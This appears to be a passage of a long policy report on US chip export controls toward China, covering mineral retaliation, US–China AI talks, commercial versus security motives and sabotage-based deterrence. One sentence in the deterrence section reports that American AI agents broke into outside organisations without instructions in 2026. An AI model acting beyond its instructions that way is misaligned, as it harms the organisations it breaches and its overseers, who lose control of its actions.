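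However, not every Chinese mineral restriction was a response to chip controls. China began requiring export licenses for seven rare earths in April 2025, two days after President Trump announced steep new tariffs. Blaming chip policy for all of that year's disruption would exaggerate its effect.

The two presidents agreed a truce in Busan, South Korea, at the end of October 2025. The United States postponed its rule on subsidiaries until 10 November 2026, according to Fox Business' *White House unveils details of 'historic' trade agreement with China*. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) listed a commitment by China to "effectively eliminate" its controls on rare earths and other critical minerals. But China only suspended them until November 2026, as DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*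 notes, so it could bring them back.

The Business Times describes a tacit understanding behind the truce, in which Washington would hold off on new technology restrictions while Chinese minerals kept flowing. In Busan, the United States used an export rule to secure minerals, with no condition about AI. China can use its hold over minerals to win relief from the controls without accepting any limit on training, which complicates the argument that the United States could offer to relax them in return for a pause in AI development.

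### Self-sufficiency and the H200

China was trying to replace foreign chips long before 2022. Its national chip investment fund raised about 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024. The second round was 47 per cent larger than the first, and the third was 69 per cent larger than the second. Critics of the controls would expect this acceleration, but three rounds are too few to establish a trend. The second round also followed American restrictions on two Chinese telecommunications companies, ZTE and Huawei, so it does not show what China would have spent without American restrictions.

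Chinese buyers did not return when the US relaxed its controls. After the Trump administration allowed sales of the H200 chip in January 2026, Beijing discouraged its companies from ordering it. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that there had been "a paucity of orders", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He thought China was building its own chip industry but was probably many years behind.

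Supporters of the controls take the refusal as evidence that Beijing wants independence whatever Washington does. Critics can reply that a country that has lost its supply once would be foolish to depend on the same supplier again. Both explanations fit the refusal, and the offer was a poor test of goodwill because it came with strict conditions and a tariff.

Chinese officials have also questioned whether American chips are safe to use. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in its H20 chip, citing calls by American legislators for location tracking. Nvidia denied that its chips had any back doors. Location checks might help verify a future agreement, but Chinese officials are likely to regard them as spying if the United States imposes them alone as part of an export ban.

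There is little evidence on whether the controls have made developers hastier, the remaining sign of a more intense race. Chinese developers publish few safety tests, so outsiders cannot tell whether they test less than they did before the controls. In the United States, companies race mainly against one another. At a forum in Hong Kong in December 2026, senior Chinese AI figures rejected calls from the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI for a slower pace. The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* quotes Gao Wen, who sits on a national advisory committee on AI, saying that "development is paramount". But Gao also said restrictions should apply to systems that could rewrite their own goals, a danger close to the one that worries many American advocates of a slowdown.

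### November 2026

The US Commerce Department released its rule on rented compute on 16 November, three days before Xi Jinping was due to host Trump in Shenzhen. China's Foreign Ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The Chinese Commerce Ministry went further, accusing Washington of departing from the understandings between the two presidents and saying China would take countermeasures if the United States persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

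A week later, China had still not retaliated. On 24 November it extended its suspension of controls on gallium, germanium and antimony, and on the same day a Chinese airline announced an order for 50 Boeing aircraft. Zhou Mi, a Commerce Ministry researcher, said in Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash* that Beijing had many options but was "having some patience" while the United States decided what it wanted. Xi also has reasons to keep relations calm until a leadership congress in 2027.

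The extension was a short concession. The previous suspension lasted a year, but the new one runs only from 28 November to 27 January 2027, according to Global Times' *China to continue suspending export controls of dual-use items* (2026). Beijing can therefore reconsider within weeks, after seeing how strictly Washington enforces its rule.

Other contacts continued. The two navies held safety talks in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November (Global Times, *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai*, 2026), and officials discussed farm trade in Beijing on 23 and 24 November (News, *China, US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board of Trade*, 2026). So far, the rule has led to a threat and a shorter truce on minerals, but no break in relations.

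### AI talks from Geneva to Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials held their first talks devoted to AI in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their technology industry. Some of the time available for discussing safety therefore went to the controls. The two governments held no second round before President Biden left office.

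That November, Biden and Xi agreed in Lima that humans, not AI, would decide whether to use nuclear weapons. China had previously resisted saying so publicly, according to GZERO Media's *China says no to AI powered nukes*. Neither side gave up much by agreeing, because neither had announced any wish to automate the decision. But both governments published the statement two years after the chip controls began.

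US–China talks became more frequent in 2026. Trump visited Beijing in May, when the presidents agreed to build a "constructive" relationship of "strategic stability". In September, Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the first AI dialogue between their teams. United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper, reported that they agreed to set up a channel for major AI incidents and to meet again before year's end.

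Both governments announced the channel at the end of Xi's visit to Washington, along with faster work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The White House said the leaders had also agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of AI, but Chinese reports continued to refer to AI. According to Xinhua's *Xi calls for translating new vision of China-U.S. relationship into action* (2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries should draw on each other's strengths in AI "rather than guarding against each other", probably an allusion to the controls.

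*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the dialogue would meet again by November. On 11 November, Bessent still hoped to build a channel for risk warnings in Shenzhen, and he wanted to exchange standards for testing large models, according to Phoenix TV's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026). United Daily News reported that the next round would be on the 27th. In December, however, The Free Press Journal reported that the status of both the channel and the dialogue was unclear, and that Bessent and He did not appear to have held a follow-up meeting on AI in Shenzhen.

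The presidents met there on 19 November, the day the new chip rule took effect. Their governments gave different accounts of what they had agreed about AI:

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Human control | Humans must take part in any major military action that uses AI | AI must always remain under human control, with no mention of military action |
| Safety risks | Bessent's goals before the meeting were risk warnings and testing standards | The two countries should communicate and coordinate more |
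| The new chip rule | A proper restriction that closes off remote access | A breach of the leaders' understandings |

The evidence for the military agreement is a television interview that Bessent gave the next day. No written statement from the meeting mentions it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Chinese wording, reported by Global Times (2026), is compatible with Bessent's account but doesn't confirm it. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* asks whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the whole operation. Neither government has said how anyone would monitor compliance, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out.

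China and the United States have discussed AI despite the controls, but the discussions have produced no limit on AI development. Each government accuses the other of breaking its word. American officials complain that China is delivering rare-earth magnets more slowly than it promised, and Chinese officials say that the November rule violated the truce. A *China Daily* editorial published just before the meeting called it contradictory for Washington to propose cooperation on AI while restricting high-technology exports.

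### The case that controls make the race worse

Some critics think the idea of a race did damage before there was much of a race. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) distinguishes three dangers: talk of a race can discourage caution and cooperation even if nobody is racing, an actual race adds pressure to cut corners, and victory could leave the winner with dangerous power. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, argues that there is little evidence of a Chinese national drive to reach superintelligence first, and that American companies and officials who insist one exists may bring it about by convincing Beijing that it must compete.

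The statements from November fit his account in one respect. Chinese ministries complained about coercion, trade and supply chains, but did not mention losing a race to superintelligence. In the interview where he announced the military agreement, Bessent said American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. But public statements are weak evidence of what Chinese leaders plan, because a government that wanted to reach superintelligence first would have good reasons to complain only about trade.

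The Cairo Review's 2025 essay *A Costly Illusion of Control* links the race directly to chip policy. It argues that concern about terrorists misusing AI turned into a campaign against China, and that no international safeguards can work without China. American developers have meanwhile become more secretive and closer to their government, so Beijing knows less about how near they are to a decisive capability and may act on a mistaken guess. The essay's most serious warning is that if Chinese leaders believed chips made in Taiwan were about to give the United States permanent superiority, they might take action against the island that they would otherwise have avoided.

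The essay's claim that American policy has blocked progress on safety is too strong. The essay itself describes China presenting a new network of AI safety organisations in Paris in February 2025, more than two years after the first chip rule, and the 2026 talks came later. A more defensible claim is that the controls have made cooperation narrower and easier to interrupt.

In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Katzke and Futerman argue more generally that a state would race to build superintelligence only if it believed that the winner would gain a decisive military advantage and that its rivals understood this. But a rival about to lose would then have a strong reason to attack first. The racers would also have less time to make sure they could control what they built. The beliefs that motivate a race therefore imply that racing is extremely dangerous. Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two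 states face a problem of trust, as in the Stag Hunt.

Denying chips to a rival is a milder step than a crash programme to build superintelligence, and whether it counts as racing depends on how the rival interprets it. Chinese officials might believe the US government if it said it wanted time for safety work and would share the benefits. But if American officials describe the controls as a way to win, Chinese officials have no reason to assume a gentler purpose.

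In *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, a guest post for the AI Futures Project, Marsh compares an international agreement with a nationally driven race in which the US government would build a lead of at least a year and then use it for safety research. He estimates that the risk of catastrophe would be at most half as high under an agreement, though he offers no calculation.

Marsh's main reason is that the race has no good ending. The United States could impose its will on the world, or hand control to AI systems that it does not fully trust. China could see either outcome coming and escalate, perhaps to war. The two countries could still make a deal, but it would be harder to verify after years of hostile chip production. Marsh would start planning now for a modest agreement under which each country could see the other's AI progress and inspect its large data centres.

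Marsh does not conclude that export controls are harmful. Opinions differ within the AI Futures Project, and he says the effect depends on which government is resisting an agreement. A wider US lead may persuade a reluctant China to negotiate, but it makes a reluctant Washington even less willing. Neither government looked eager in late 2026. Trump said in November that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, and the Chinese experts in Hong Kong rejected a slowdown. As long as an American president is among those resisting, Marsh's reasoning gives little support for using controls to reach an agreement.

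### Three replies from supporters

Some supporters say most of the diplomatic damage is already done. This is a reasonable defence of the existing controls but not of new ones, since the rules of 2024, 2025 and 2026 each brought a new response. The damage from the November rule is still unknown.

Others argue that China would race anyway. In 2017, five years before the first chip rule, the government set a goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. China also sought dominance in batteries, solar panels and electric cars, though no American ban on supplies forced it to. These cases make it hard to believe that Chinese leaders would have accepted dependence on Nvidia indefinitely. But even if China would have sought self-sufficiency without the controls, it might have done so less urgently, because a company with plenty of Nvidia chips has little reason to rewrite its software for Huawei's.

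The last reply is that relaxing the controls would not restore trust, and the H200 episode supports it. But Busan suggests that relaxation can secure something specific in return. When Washington postponed its rule on subsidiaries, China suspended its mineral controls and largely kept them suspended for a year, although this did not make the two governments trust each other. A limit on AI could begin with a similar exchange, provided Washington had not already traded the relevant controls for something else.

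### Threats to disable a rival's project

*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes a way to keep the peace without much trust. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence. If one state tried to build AI that could give it dominance, its rivals would disable the project. They might begin with spying and covert sabotage, move to open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, and as a last resort bomb the data centres. Each state would expect this and so would not try. Hendrycks and his colleagues think the threat already exists. They want governments to make it more predictable by stating what would provoke an attack, and to build data centres away from cities.

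Suppose China is deciding whether to sabotage an American project. Let w be the chance that the project would bring American dominance if nobody interfered, D China's loss in that event, k the chance that sabotage would prevent it, and R the expected cost of American retaliation. Sabotage is worthwhile for China when

k × w × D > R.

Suppose D is 1 and R is 0.2. With a narrow compute gap, w might be 0.2 and k 0.5. The left side is then 0.10, so China holds back. If the gap widens and w rises to 0.6, the left side becomes 0.30 and an attack is worthwhile. This makes the threat of attack credible, which is how the scheme is supposed to restrain the leader.

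But a state with far more compute is also harder to sabotage. It can spread its work over more sites, keep spare capacity and use better AI to defend its networks. If k falls to 0.3, the left side drops to 0.18 and the threat of sabotage no longer deters. The most dangerous period is in between, when China expects American dominance but can still prevent it, because its leaders would have a reason to attack before they lost the chance. Controls that widen the gap slowly would prolong this period, and a sudden widening might begin it without warning.

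A wide American lead also makes deterrence less mutual. The United States has little need to threaten a Chinese project that is years behind, so deterrence becomes mainly a Chinese threat against American data centres. It would work only if American leaders accepted that vulnerability, which is unlikely if their declared aim is to stay ahead.

Sabotage also requires each side to know where the other's main projects are and how far they have progressed, and smuggled or domestically made chips are harder for American intelligence to track. Accidents could also cause confusion. In 2026, American AI agents broke into outside organisations without instructions. If they had broken into a Chinese power company, Beijing might have mistaken it for an American attack. A working incident channel would let Washington explain quickly, and would be useful whether or not the controls remain.

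### Why the cause is hard to isolate

The effect of the chip controls is hard to isolate because nobody can observe what would have happened without them. Over the same four years, the United States and China also clashed over tariffs and Taiwan, the United States changed presidents, and AI became far more capable. Any of these could have increased Chinese spending or reduced trust.

The strongest direct evidence is a response that came quickly and named its cause, as the rare-earth controls of October 2025 did. Share prices are another clue. On 17 November 2026, the day after the rule on rented compute, shares in the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu fell by as much as 6.5 and 6.8 per cent, while those of the chipmaker SMIC rose by as much as 9 per cent, according to The Business Times. Investors apparently expected the rule to hurt Chinese AI companies and increase demand for Chinese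 chips. But one day's trading does not show whether Chinese leaders became less willing to accept a limit.

The next few months may not settle the matter either. The wider trade truce expires on 10 January 2027 (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*), and the suspension of the mineral controls ends 17 days later. If Beijing lets the suspension lapse, critics will blame the chip rule, but a failure to renew the truce could explain the lapse equally well.

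## Do US chip controls serve security or commercial advantage?

The US government says its chip controls protect national security, while the Chinese government calls them economic coercion. The evidence points to different motives for different decisions. A security motive best explains the 2022 and 2023 rules, which officials imposed over the objections of American chip companies. In 2025, the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H20 and then the more powerful H200 in return for a share of the revenue. Commercial interests and trade bargaining explain most of that change.

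### What each motive predicts

One would expect a government that restricts chips for security to accept lost sales, decide which sales to allow based on what the buyer could do with the chips, and refuse to lift a restriction in exchange for money or concessions on other goods. A government with a commercial motive would instead protect its companies' revenue and market share, and relax a rule when an important company complains.

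American companies have different interests, however, and a rule that costs Nvidia billions may still benefit Microsoft. Nvidia and AMD design chips, so they gain when Chinese companies can bid for them. Cloud companies and AI developers buy chips, so shutting out Chinese buyers leaves them with more of a scarce supply and weaker competition from Chinese models.

Security and commercial interests conflicted in 2025 over a proposal to make chipmakers serve American buyers before Chinese ones. Microsoft endorsed it, Amazon reportedly supported it, and Nvidia opposed it. Congress left it out of the annual defence bill (Roll Call, 2026). Bloomberg called the removal a win for Nvidia's lobbying, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Congress moves to limit advanced chip exports to China* (2025). American buyers soon got some of the same protection through a condition that H200 sales to China must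 take no factory capacity from them, quoted in Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026). The condition helps American cloud companies and preserves the American lead in compute, so it is consistent with either a commercial or a security motive.

Anthropic supports strict controls and has a commercial interest in them. It competes with cheap Chinese models, and it trains its own on chips that TSMC makes for Nvidia, Google and Amazon, so Chinese orders compete for the same factories. However, Anthropic says it gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party, and it has asked for legal waiting periods that would delay its own products. The cut-off also benefited it commercially by making its models harder to distil. Claims about China from either Anthropic or Nvidia therefore need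 support from people with no commercial stake in the controls.

### The rules that cost chipmakers sales

Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, gave a speech on 16 September 2022, three weeks before the first rule, that critics often cite as evidence of an economic aim. Sullivan (2022) said the United States had previously tried to stay only a couple of generations ahead in key technologies, on a "sliding scale". For advanced logic and memory chips, it now had to "maintain as large of a lead as possible". BIS quoted the phrase when it briefed the public on the new rules in October, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2022).

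The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) justified the controls by saying that China used advanced chips to develop weapons of mass destruction, speed up military decisions, build autonomous military systems and monitor its citizens. It did not mention AI accidents or loss of control over AI.

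A government that only wanted to keep chips out of weapons laboratories would not need the largest possible lead over the whole Chinese economy. Sullivan openly described keeping the American edge as both a domestic and a national security issue, and he presented export controls as part of the same strategy as $52 billion in subsidies for American chipmaking. His defenders can answer that a narrow military control would not work, because the same chip can run a shop's website or a weapons simulation.

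The costs of the controls are better evidence of the government's motive than the speech. When the government first restricted the A100 and H100 in August 2022, Nvidia warned that it could lose up to $400 million in sales, as Fortune (2022) reported. The government asked for no payment or trade concession in return. There was also little American chatbot industry to protect, since OpenAI did not release ChatGPT until almost eight weeks after the October rule.

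In October 2023, BIS tightened the limits to stop Nvidia from selling chips designed to fall just below them. In July, the chief executives of Intel, Qualcomm and Nvidia had already prepared to lobby in Washington, hoping to persuade officials that new restrictions would disrupt diplomacy with China, according to Fortune (2023). Two days later, the Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Statement on Potential Additional Government Restrictions on Semiconductors* (2023) defended access to the world's largest market for ordinary chips. Michael McCaul, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, replied that the White House must put security ahead of commercial interests (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *McCaul Statement Ahead of Chip CEOs Efforts to Stop U.S. Export Controls*, 2023).

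The Biden administration tightened the rule despite public pressure from three of the country's largest chip companies. American cloud companies probably benefited, because H100s were scarce that year, but the companies on record as lobbying wanted looser limits.

### The global rule and its withdrawal

The global diffusion rule of January 2025 is harder to classify as a security or commercial measure. The Biden administration said the rule would stop chips from reaching China through third countries and keep the most advanced AI development in the United States and allied states. Nvidia and the cloud company Oracle publicly attacked the rule, while Anthropic wanted to keep and strengthen it.

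The AI Diffusion Rule would have favoured large American cloud companies over foreign ones. They could obtain a general authorisation to build data centres abroad, provided they kept at least half their compute in the United States. But Microsoft asked the new administration to relax the rule's limits on countries outside the most trusted group, so the rule was not simply what the cloud industry wanted. Security explains the rule better than commercial advantage does, though it would also have benefited the companies that Washington found easiest to supervise.

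The Trump administration's withdrawal of the rule in May 2025 helped Nvidia and cloud companies abroad. Officials promised a replacement, but Semafor's *Trump may not replace Biden-era AI rule* (2025) reported in July that they were considering whether to abandon the replacement as they sought leverage in trade talks. A replacement came only in November 2026. Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips* says the 18-month gap allowed data centres to multiply in countries such as Singapore, where Chinese companies could rent them. Closing that route sooner would have reduced Nvidia's sales, a loss we would expect a government motivated by security to accept.

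### The H20 and a 15 per cent payment

The administration did accept such a cost in April 2025, when it stopped sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China and could not easily sell elsewhere. Sims reports in *Trump briefly considered breaking up Nvidia to spur competition, then backed off* that the ban halved Nvidia's Chinese market share and cost it billions of dollars.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, then campaigned to reverse the decision. He travelled with President Trump, testified to Congress and found allies in the White House. He argued that American chips should be the world's standard and that the ban was giving a huge market to Chinese companies. In July he made his case in the Oval Office, and within days Nvidia said sales could resume, according to The New York Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang wins US chip sales reversal, boosts AI dominance*.

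Officials gave several reasons for the reversal. They linked it to a deal on Chinese rare-earth magnets, although *How Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang won over Trump* (Mukherjee, 2025) reported that insiders credited Huang. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that the H20 was no longer Nvidia's fastest chip. Officials also hoped to keep Chinese developers dependent on American hardware.

Lutnick's reason is a poor security test, because how much a chip adds to Chinese capabilities depends little on what Nvidia sells to Americans. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, proposed comparing a chip with the best one that China could make in volume. In a letter described in Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators criticize decision to resume Nvidia H20 GPU shipments to China*, he wrote that the H20 was well above that level. He would have let the limit rise as Chinese chips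 improved, staying just ahead of them, whereas under Lutnick's reasoning it would rise whenever Nvidia released a better chip.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took Lutnick's approach further in November 2025. He called Blackwell chips Nvidia's current "crown jewel" but said China might be able to buy them once they were a few steps behind the newest model, perhaps in 12 or 24 months (Tom's Hardware's *Echoing Trump's sentiments, America's finance chief Bessent says the most advanced AI*). This was close to the sliding scale Sullivan had rejected three years earlier.

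In August 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia and AMD would pay the government 15 per cent of their revenue from AI chip sales to China in exchange for export approvals. The payment did nothing to reduce any danger from the sales, and if there was no danger, there was no security reason to charge it. The deal raised little money because Beijing discouraged Chinese companies from buying the chips.

### The H200 and a 25 per cent share

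The H200 decision followed a similar course. In November 2025, Lutnick said that Huang "really wants to sell those chips", that an enormous number of other people wanted the matter considered carefully, and that Trump would decide (Combs, 2025, *Trump to decide if China can buy Nvidia's H200 chip*). Huang met Trump and Republican senators on 3 December. The Los Angeles Times' *Why is Nvidia's CEO lobbying Republicans on AI chip sales to China?* (2025) quotes him as saying that American companies should have the best chips first, but that China would no longer accept degraded ones.

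The next day, six senators from both parties introduced a bill that would impose a ban of at least 30 months on exporting chips stronger than those already permitted. Trump nevertheless approved the H200 that month and raised the government's share to 25 per cent.

Nvidia's chips are made in Taiwan. Those bound for China must first enter the United States for a security review, and the government charges a 25 per cent import tariff when they arrive (Congressional Research Service, 2026). Washington probably collects the money this way because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. The review includes independent testing of each product's performance, which could catch an exporter who understates a chip's power, but the tariff itself has no obvious security purpose.

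A high enough tariff could reduce sales. If Chinese companies had a fixed budget and paid the whole 25 per cent tariff, they would buy a fifth fewer chips. But the US government earns more as sales increase, so the tariff gives it a reason to approve sales. At an illustrative price of $25,000 per chip, every 100,000 chips sold would bring in about $625 million.

### What the licence records show

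In November 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee published details of how BIS had used its discretion on 21 licence applications covering December 2025 to May 2026. BIS had approved 879,868 of the more than 3.4 million chips requested for Chinese companies, according to the Associated Press's *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). The chips were Nvidia H200s and AMD's roughly comparable MI325Xs.

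An H200 matches an H100 in arithmetic performance, so the approved chips were equivalent to roughly 900,000 H100s. That is nearly a third of the compute ChinaTalk had estimated Chinese AI companies could use in April. The full request would have more than doubled it.

The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. All four companies are on the Pentagon's list of firms with alleged ties to the Chinese military, and together they account for 31 per cent of the total. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* quotes Chris McGuire, a former US official, who called this "astonishing" and doubted that Commerce had carried out a serious security review. BIS replied that the January 2026 rule had added significant security requirements.

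Very few of these chips seem to have reached China. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* notes that the records marked several large approved orders as "not shipped". In July, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that H200 exports had been "minimal", as Shepardson and Freifeld reported for Reuters. Nvidia told investors in August that the Chinese government had restricted some sales, and in November said it had stopped shipping the chip.

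Approvals are better evidence of American motives than deliveries, because Beijing caused much of the difference between the two. BIS granted only about a quarter of what the companies requested, so it did not simply do what Nvidia wanted. But a government following Sullivan's policy of keeping the largest possible lead would hardly have approved that many chips, or so many for companies on its own military list.

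### Treasury, Commerce and Nvidia

By late 2026, parts of the government were openly pursuing different policies. On 13 November, Bessent said that the Treasury, the State and Defense departments and the US Trade Representative had wanted for months to put the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed on an export blacklist. The Korea Times' *Bessent blames Lutnick's Commerce Department for not restricting Nvidia chips to China* (2026) reports him saying that Commerce "has the pen" and should explain the delay. *The New York Times* had reported that Lutnick resisted tighter limits on Nvidia's advanced chips.

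Accounts conflict over whether Nvidia intervened in the Commerce Department's investigation of Megaspeed. Rhodium Group's December research note, *Recursive Self-Denial*, cites reports that Commerce paused the investigation after Nvidia's general counsel contacted the department's Bureau of Industry and Security. A person familiar with the investigation denied that Nvidia had intervened, according to Financial Express' *Why is US Treasury secy Bessent criticising Commerce chief Lutnick*. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has agreed to testify to the Senate on 10 December.

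Rhodium also says that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the November rule on rented compute, although BIS issued it. Commerce blacklisted Megaspeed a week later. But Bessent did not consistently oppose sales. He said on 13 November that Trump wanted China to receive no Nvidia chips "above H100s", and a week later that no further limits on older chips were needed. The H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory, so the first statement is hard to reconcile with the approvals that the second left in place.

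Huang had resigned on 12 November after news reports about his personal relationships, including one with a former Megaspeed executive whom US officials suspect of ties to Chinese intelligence. China denies the allegation, and Huang says he never suspected such ties. His return revealed more about chip policy than his resignation did. Nvidia's board reinstated him on 23 November, and Trump said that he had convinced its members and that falling share prices had made this easier. NPR's *Trump claims credit as Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia* (2026) reports that the shares then rose more than 30 per cent in a day.

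The board relied on government assurances that Huang posed no national security risk, although its own investigation was still under way. Trump's public case was mainly economic. He said Nvidia and the American economy needed Huang's leadership to prosper, and later that the country had narrowly avoided a market collapse. If a fall in Nvidia's share price can threaten the wider market, an administration has a reason to be lenient with the company even if no official profits personally.

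On 3 December, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that smugglers had taken computers containing Nvidia chips into China, after long denying it. He said Nvidia had not knowingly broken any rule and the diversion happened among "our customers' customers' customer", according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, after Megaspeed blocked some inspections and 17 months before the US government blacklisted it. But Nvidia had opposed the Chip Security Act, which would make location checks compulsory.

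Democrats focused on financial ties between Nvidia and the administration. WKYU's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that Nvidia gave $25 million towards Trump's White House ballroom, and that Trump and Lutnick both have investments in Nvidia. Huang said he had not known about the investments and did not believe Trump expected anything in return for supporting him. Nothing made public at the hearing established that money was exchanged for policy. The holdings are still a conflict of interest, because both men could influence decisions that affect the value of their shares.

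### Which motive explains which decision

| Decision | Main losers | Main winners | Best explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 rule | Nvidia, AMD and makers of chip equipment | Chinese chip designers, US chip buyers | Security, broadly defined |
| October 2023 rule | Nvidia, AMD | Chinese chip designers, US chip buyers | Security |
| January 2025 global rule | Nvidia, foreign cloud companies | Large US cloud companies | Security, with a commercial benefit |
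| April 2025 H20 ban | Nvidia | Huawei | Security |
| H20 reversal, July to August 2025 | Huawei | Nvidia, AMD, US government revenue | Trade bargaining and commerce |
| H200 approval, December 2025 | Huawei | Nvidia, AMD, US government revenue | Commerce, with security conditions |
| November 2026 rule on rented compute | Nvidia, cloud companies in South-East Asia | US chip buyers | Security, hastened by scandal |

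Huang rejects the distinction between commerce and security. He argues that the United States keeps its influence if China depends on American chips, whereas a ban strengthens Huawei and other Chinese rivals. In The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026), he accepts that national security must set some boundaries. He also has a financial interest in the sales and has valued China's AI market at $50 billion.

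Independent critics make related arguments. Paul Triolo, an analyst of Chinese technology policy, has argued that the controls reach well beyond their stated military purpose and push Chinese companies to build supply chains without American firms. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank partly funded by technology companies, warns that chipmakers with less Chinese revenue will spend less on research and eventually lose their lead.

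That warning is less persuasive while factories cannot meet demand. ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) reports that chip manufacturing, packaging and memory supplies have all struggled to keep up. If Nvidia cannot sell a chip in China, it can therefore usually sell it to another buyer. The H20 was an exception because Nvidia had built it specifically for China. Even so, while the H20 ban was still in force, Nvidia became the first company worth more than $4 trillion. The foundation's argument would be stronger if demand for AI fell, and it already applies better to ordinary chips and chipmaking machines, which are easier to produce in larger numbers.

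Defenders of the controls dispute the claim that sales would preserve American influence. Feith cites Institute for Progress estimates suggesting that Huawei makes far too few chips to replace Nvidia worldwide. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that China would build its own chip industry in any case, and that selling it chips would give it "a big boost" in the meantime. Beijing's restrictions on H200 purchases support his view of China's intentions. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* adds that Chinese policy tends to restrict foreign companies' market access as domestic ones catch up. Keeping China dependent on American chips would require its cooperation, which it has reasons to withhold.

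### When a mixed motive weakens the safety argument

A chip that never reaches China cannot be used there to train a Chinese model, whatever the reason for withholding it. If having fewer frontier developers would make the world safer, it would do so even if officials imposed the controls only to help Microsoft. Evidence that someone profits from a control is therefore a reason to examine the argument for the control more carefully, but it does not refute that argument. Likewise, Nvidia's case for selling chips to China could be correct even though it serves the company.

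A government's motive matters for predicting what it will do next. The safety argument needs controls that last for years, and a government that values revenue may abandon them while they are still needed. Amodei hopes for a wider lead over the next three to five years. As an illustration, if there were a 20 per cent chance each year that Washington would trade the controls away, the controls would have a 51 per cent chance of lasting three years and a 33 per cent chance of lasting five. Washington has already reversed its position on the H20 chip within three months.

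A commercial motive can also distort a rule's design. An export limit based on Nvidia's newest product would let Chinese compute grow as fast as Nvidia's technology improved, a year or two behind. And officials who want to protect revenue have less reason to look for smuggling, since Nvidia earns revenue from smuggled chips too.

Selling export approvals also weakens the controls as leverage, because China doesn't have to accept a limit on AI training to get chips it can buy.

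A pure security motive would not be enough for the safety argument either, because a government that only wants to stay ahead of China's military may not intend to slow down.

In one of Rhodium's scenarios, Trump makes deals with Beijing and lets Chinese companies rent American compute through the large US cloud providers, which would earn the fees. In the other, Washington enforces its controls strictly and withdraws the H200 licences. By 2030, the United States has three to five times China's compute in the first scenario and five to 17 times in the second, depending on how quickly Chinese chipmaking grows. At 3.25 months of lead per doubling, the US lead would be about two and a half to six months shorter in the first scenario than in the second. Rhodium thinks an outcome between the two is most likely, because fear of Chinese retaliation and the changing influence of technology executives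 in the White House will keep Washington from committing to either.

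## Why have AI safety organisations supported chip controls, and are they hawkish?

Officials have sometimes loosened chip controls in exchange for revenue, but many AI safety organisations have lobbied to tighten them. Most of those active in Washington want to restrict China's compute, and a few want the same limits on every country. Critics call the first group hawkish, meaning it favours confronting China to keep the United States ahead. The label fits organisations that ask for little beyond chip controls better than it fits those that also want limits on American developers.

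### Who wants what

Anthropic has a commercial interest in the controls, but it also presents itself as a safety organisation. Its *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025), which summarises what it told the Commerce Department about the global diffusion rule, proposed letting middle-tier countries with secure data centres obtain more chips through agreements between governments. It also proposed lowering the limit on how many chips those countries could buy without a licence. The limit was about 1,700 H100s, worth roughly $40 million, and smugglers could stay under it by splitting their orders. In February 2026, after meeting Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, Senator Elizabeth Warren announced plans for a bipartisan bill to ban some chip sales to China, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO's Hill blitz boosts China chip ban* (2026).

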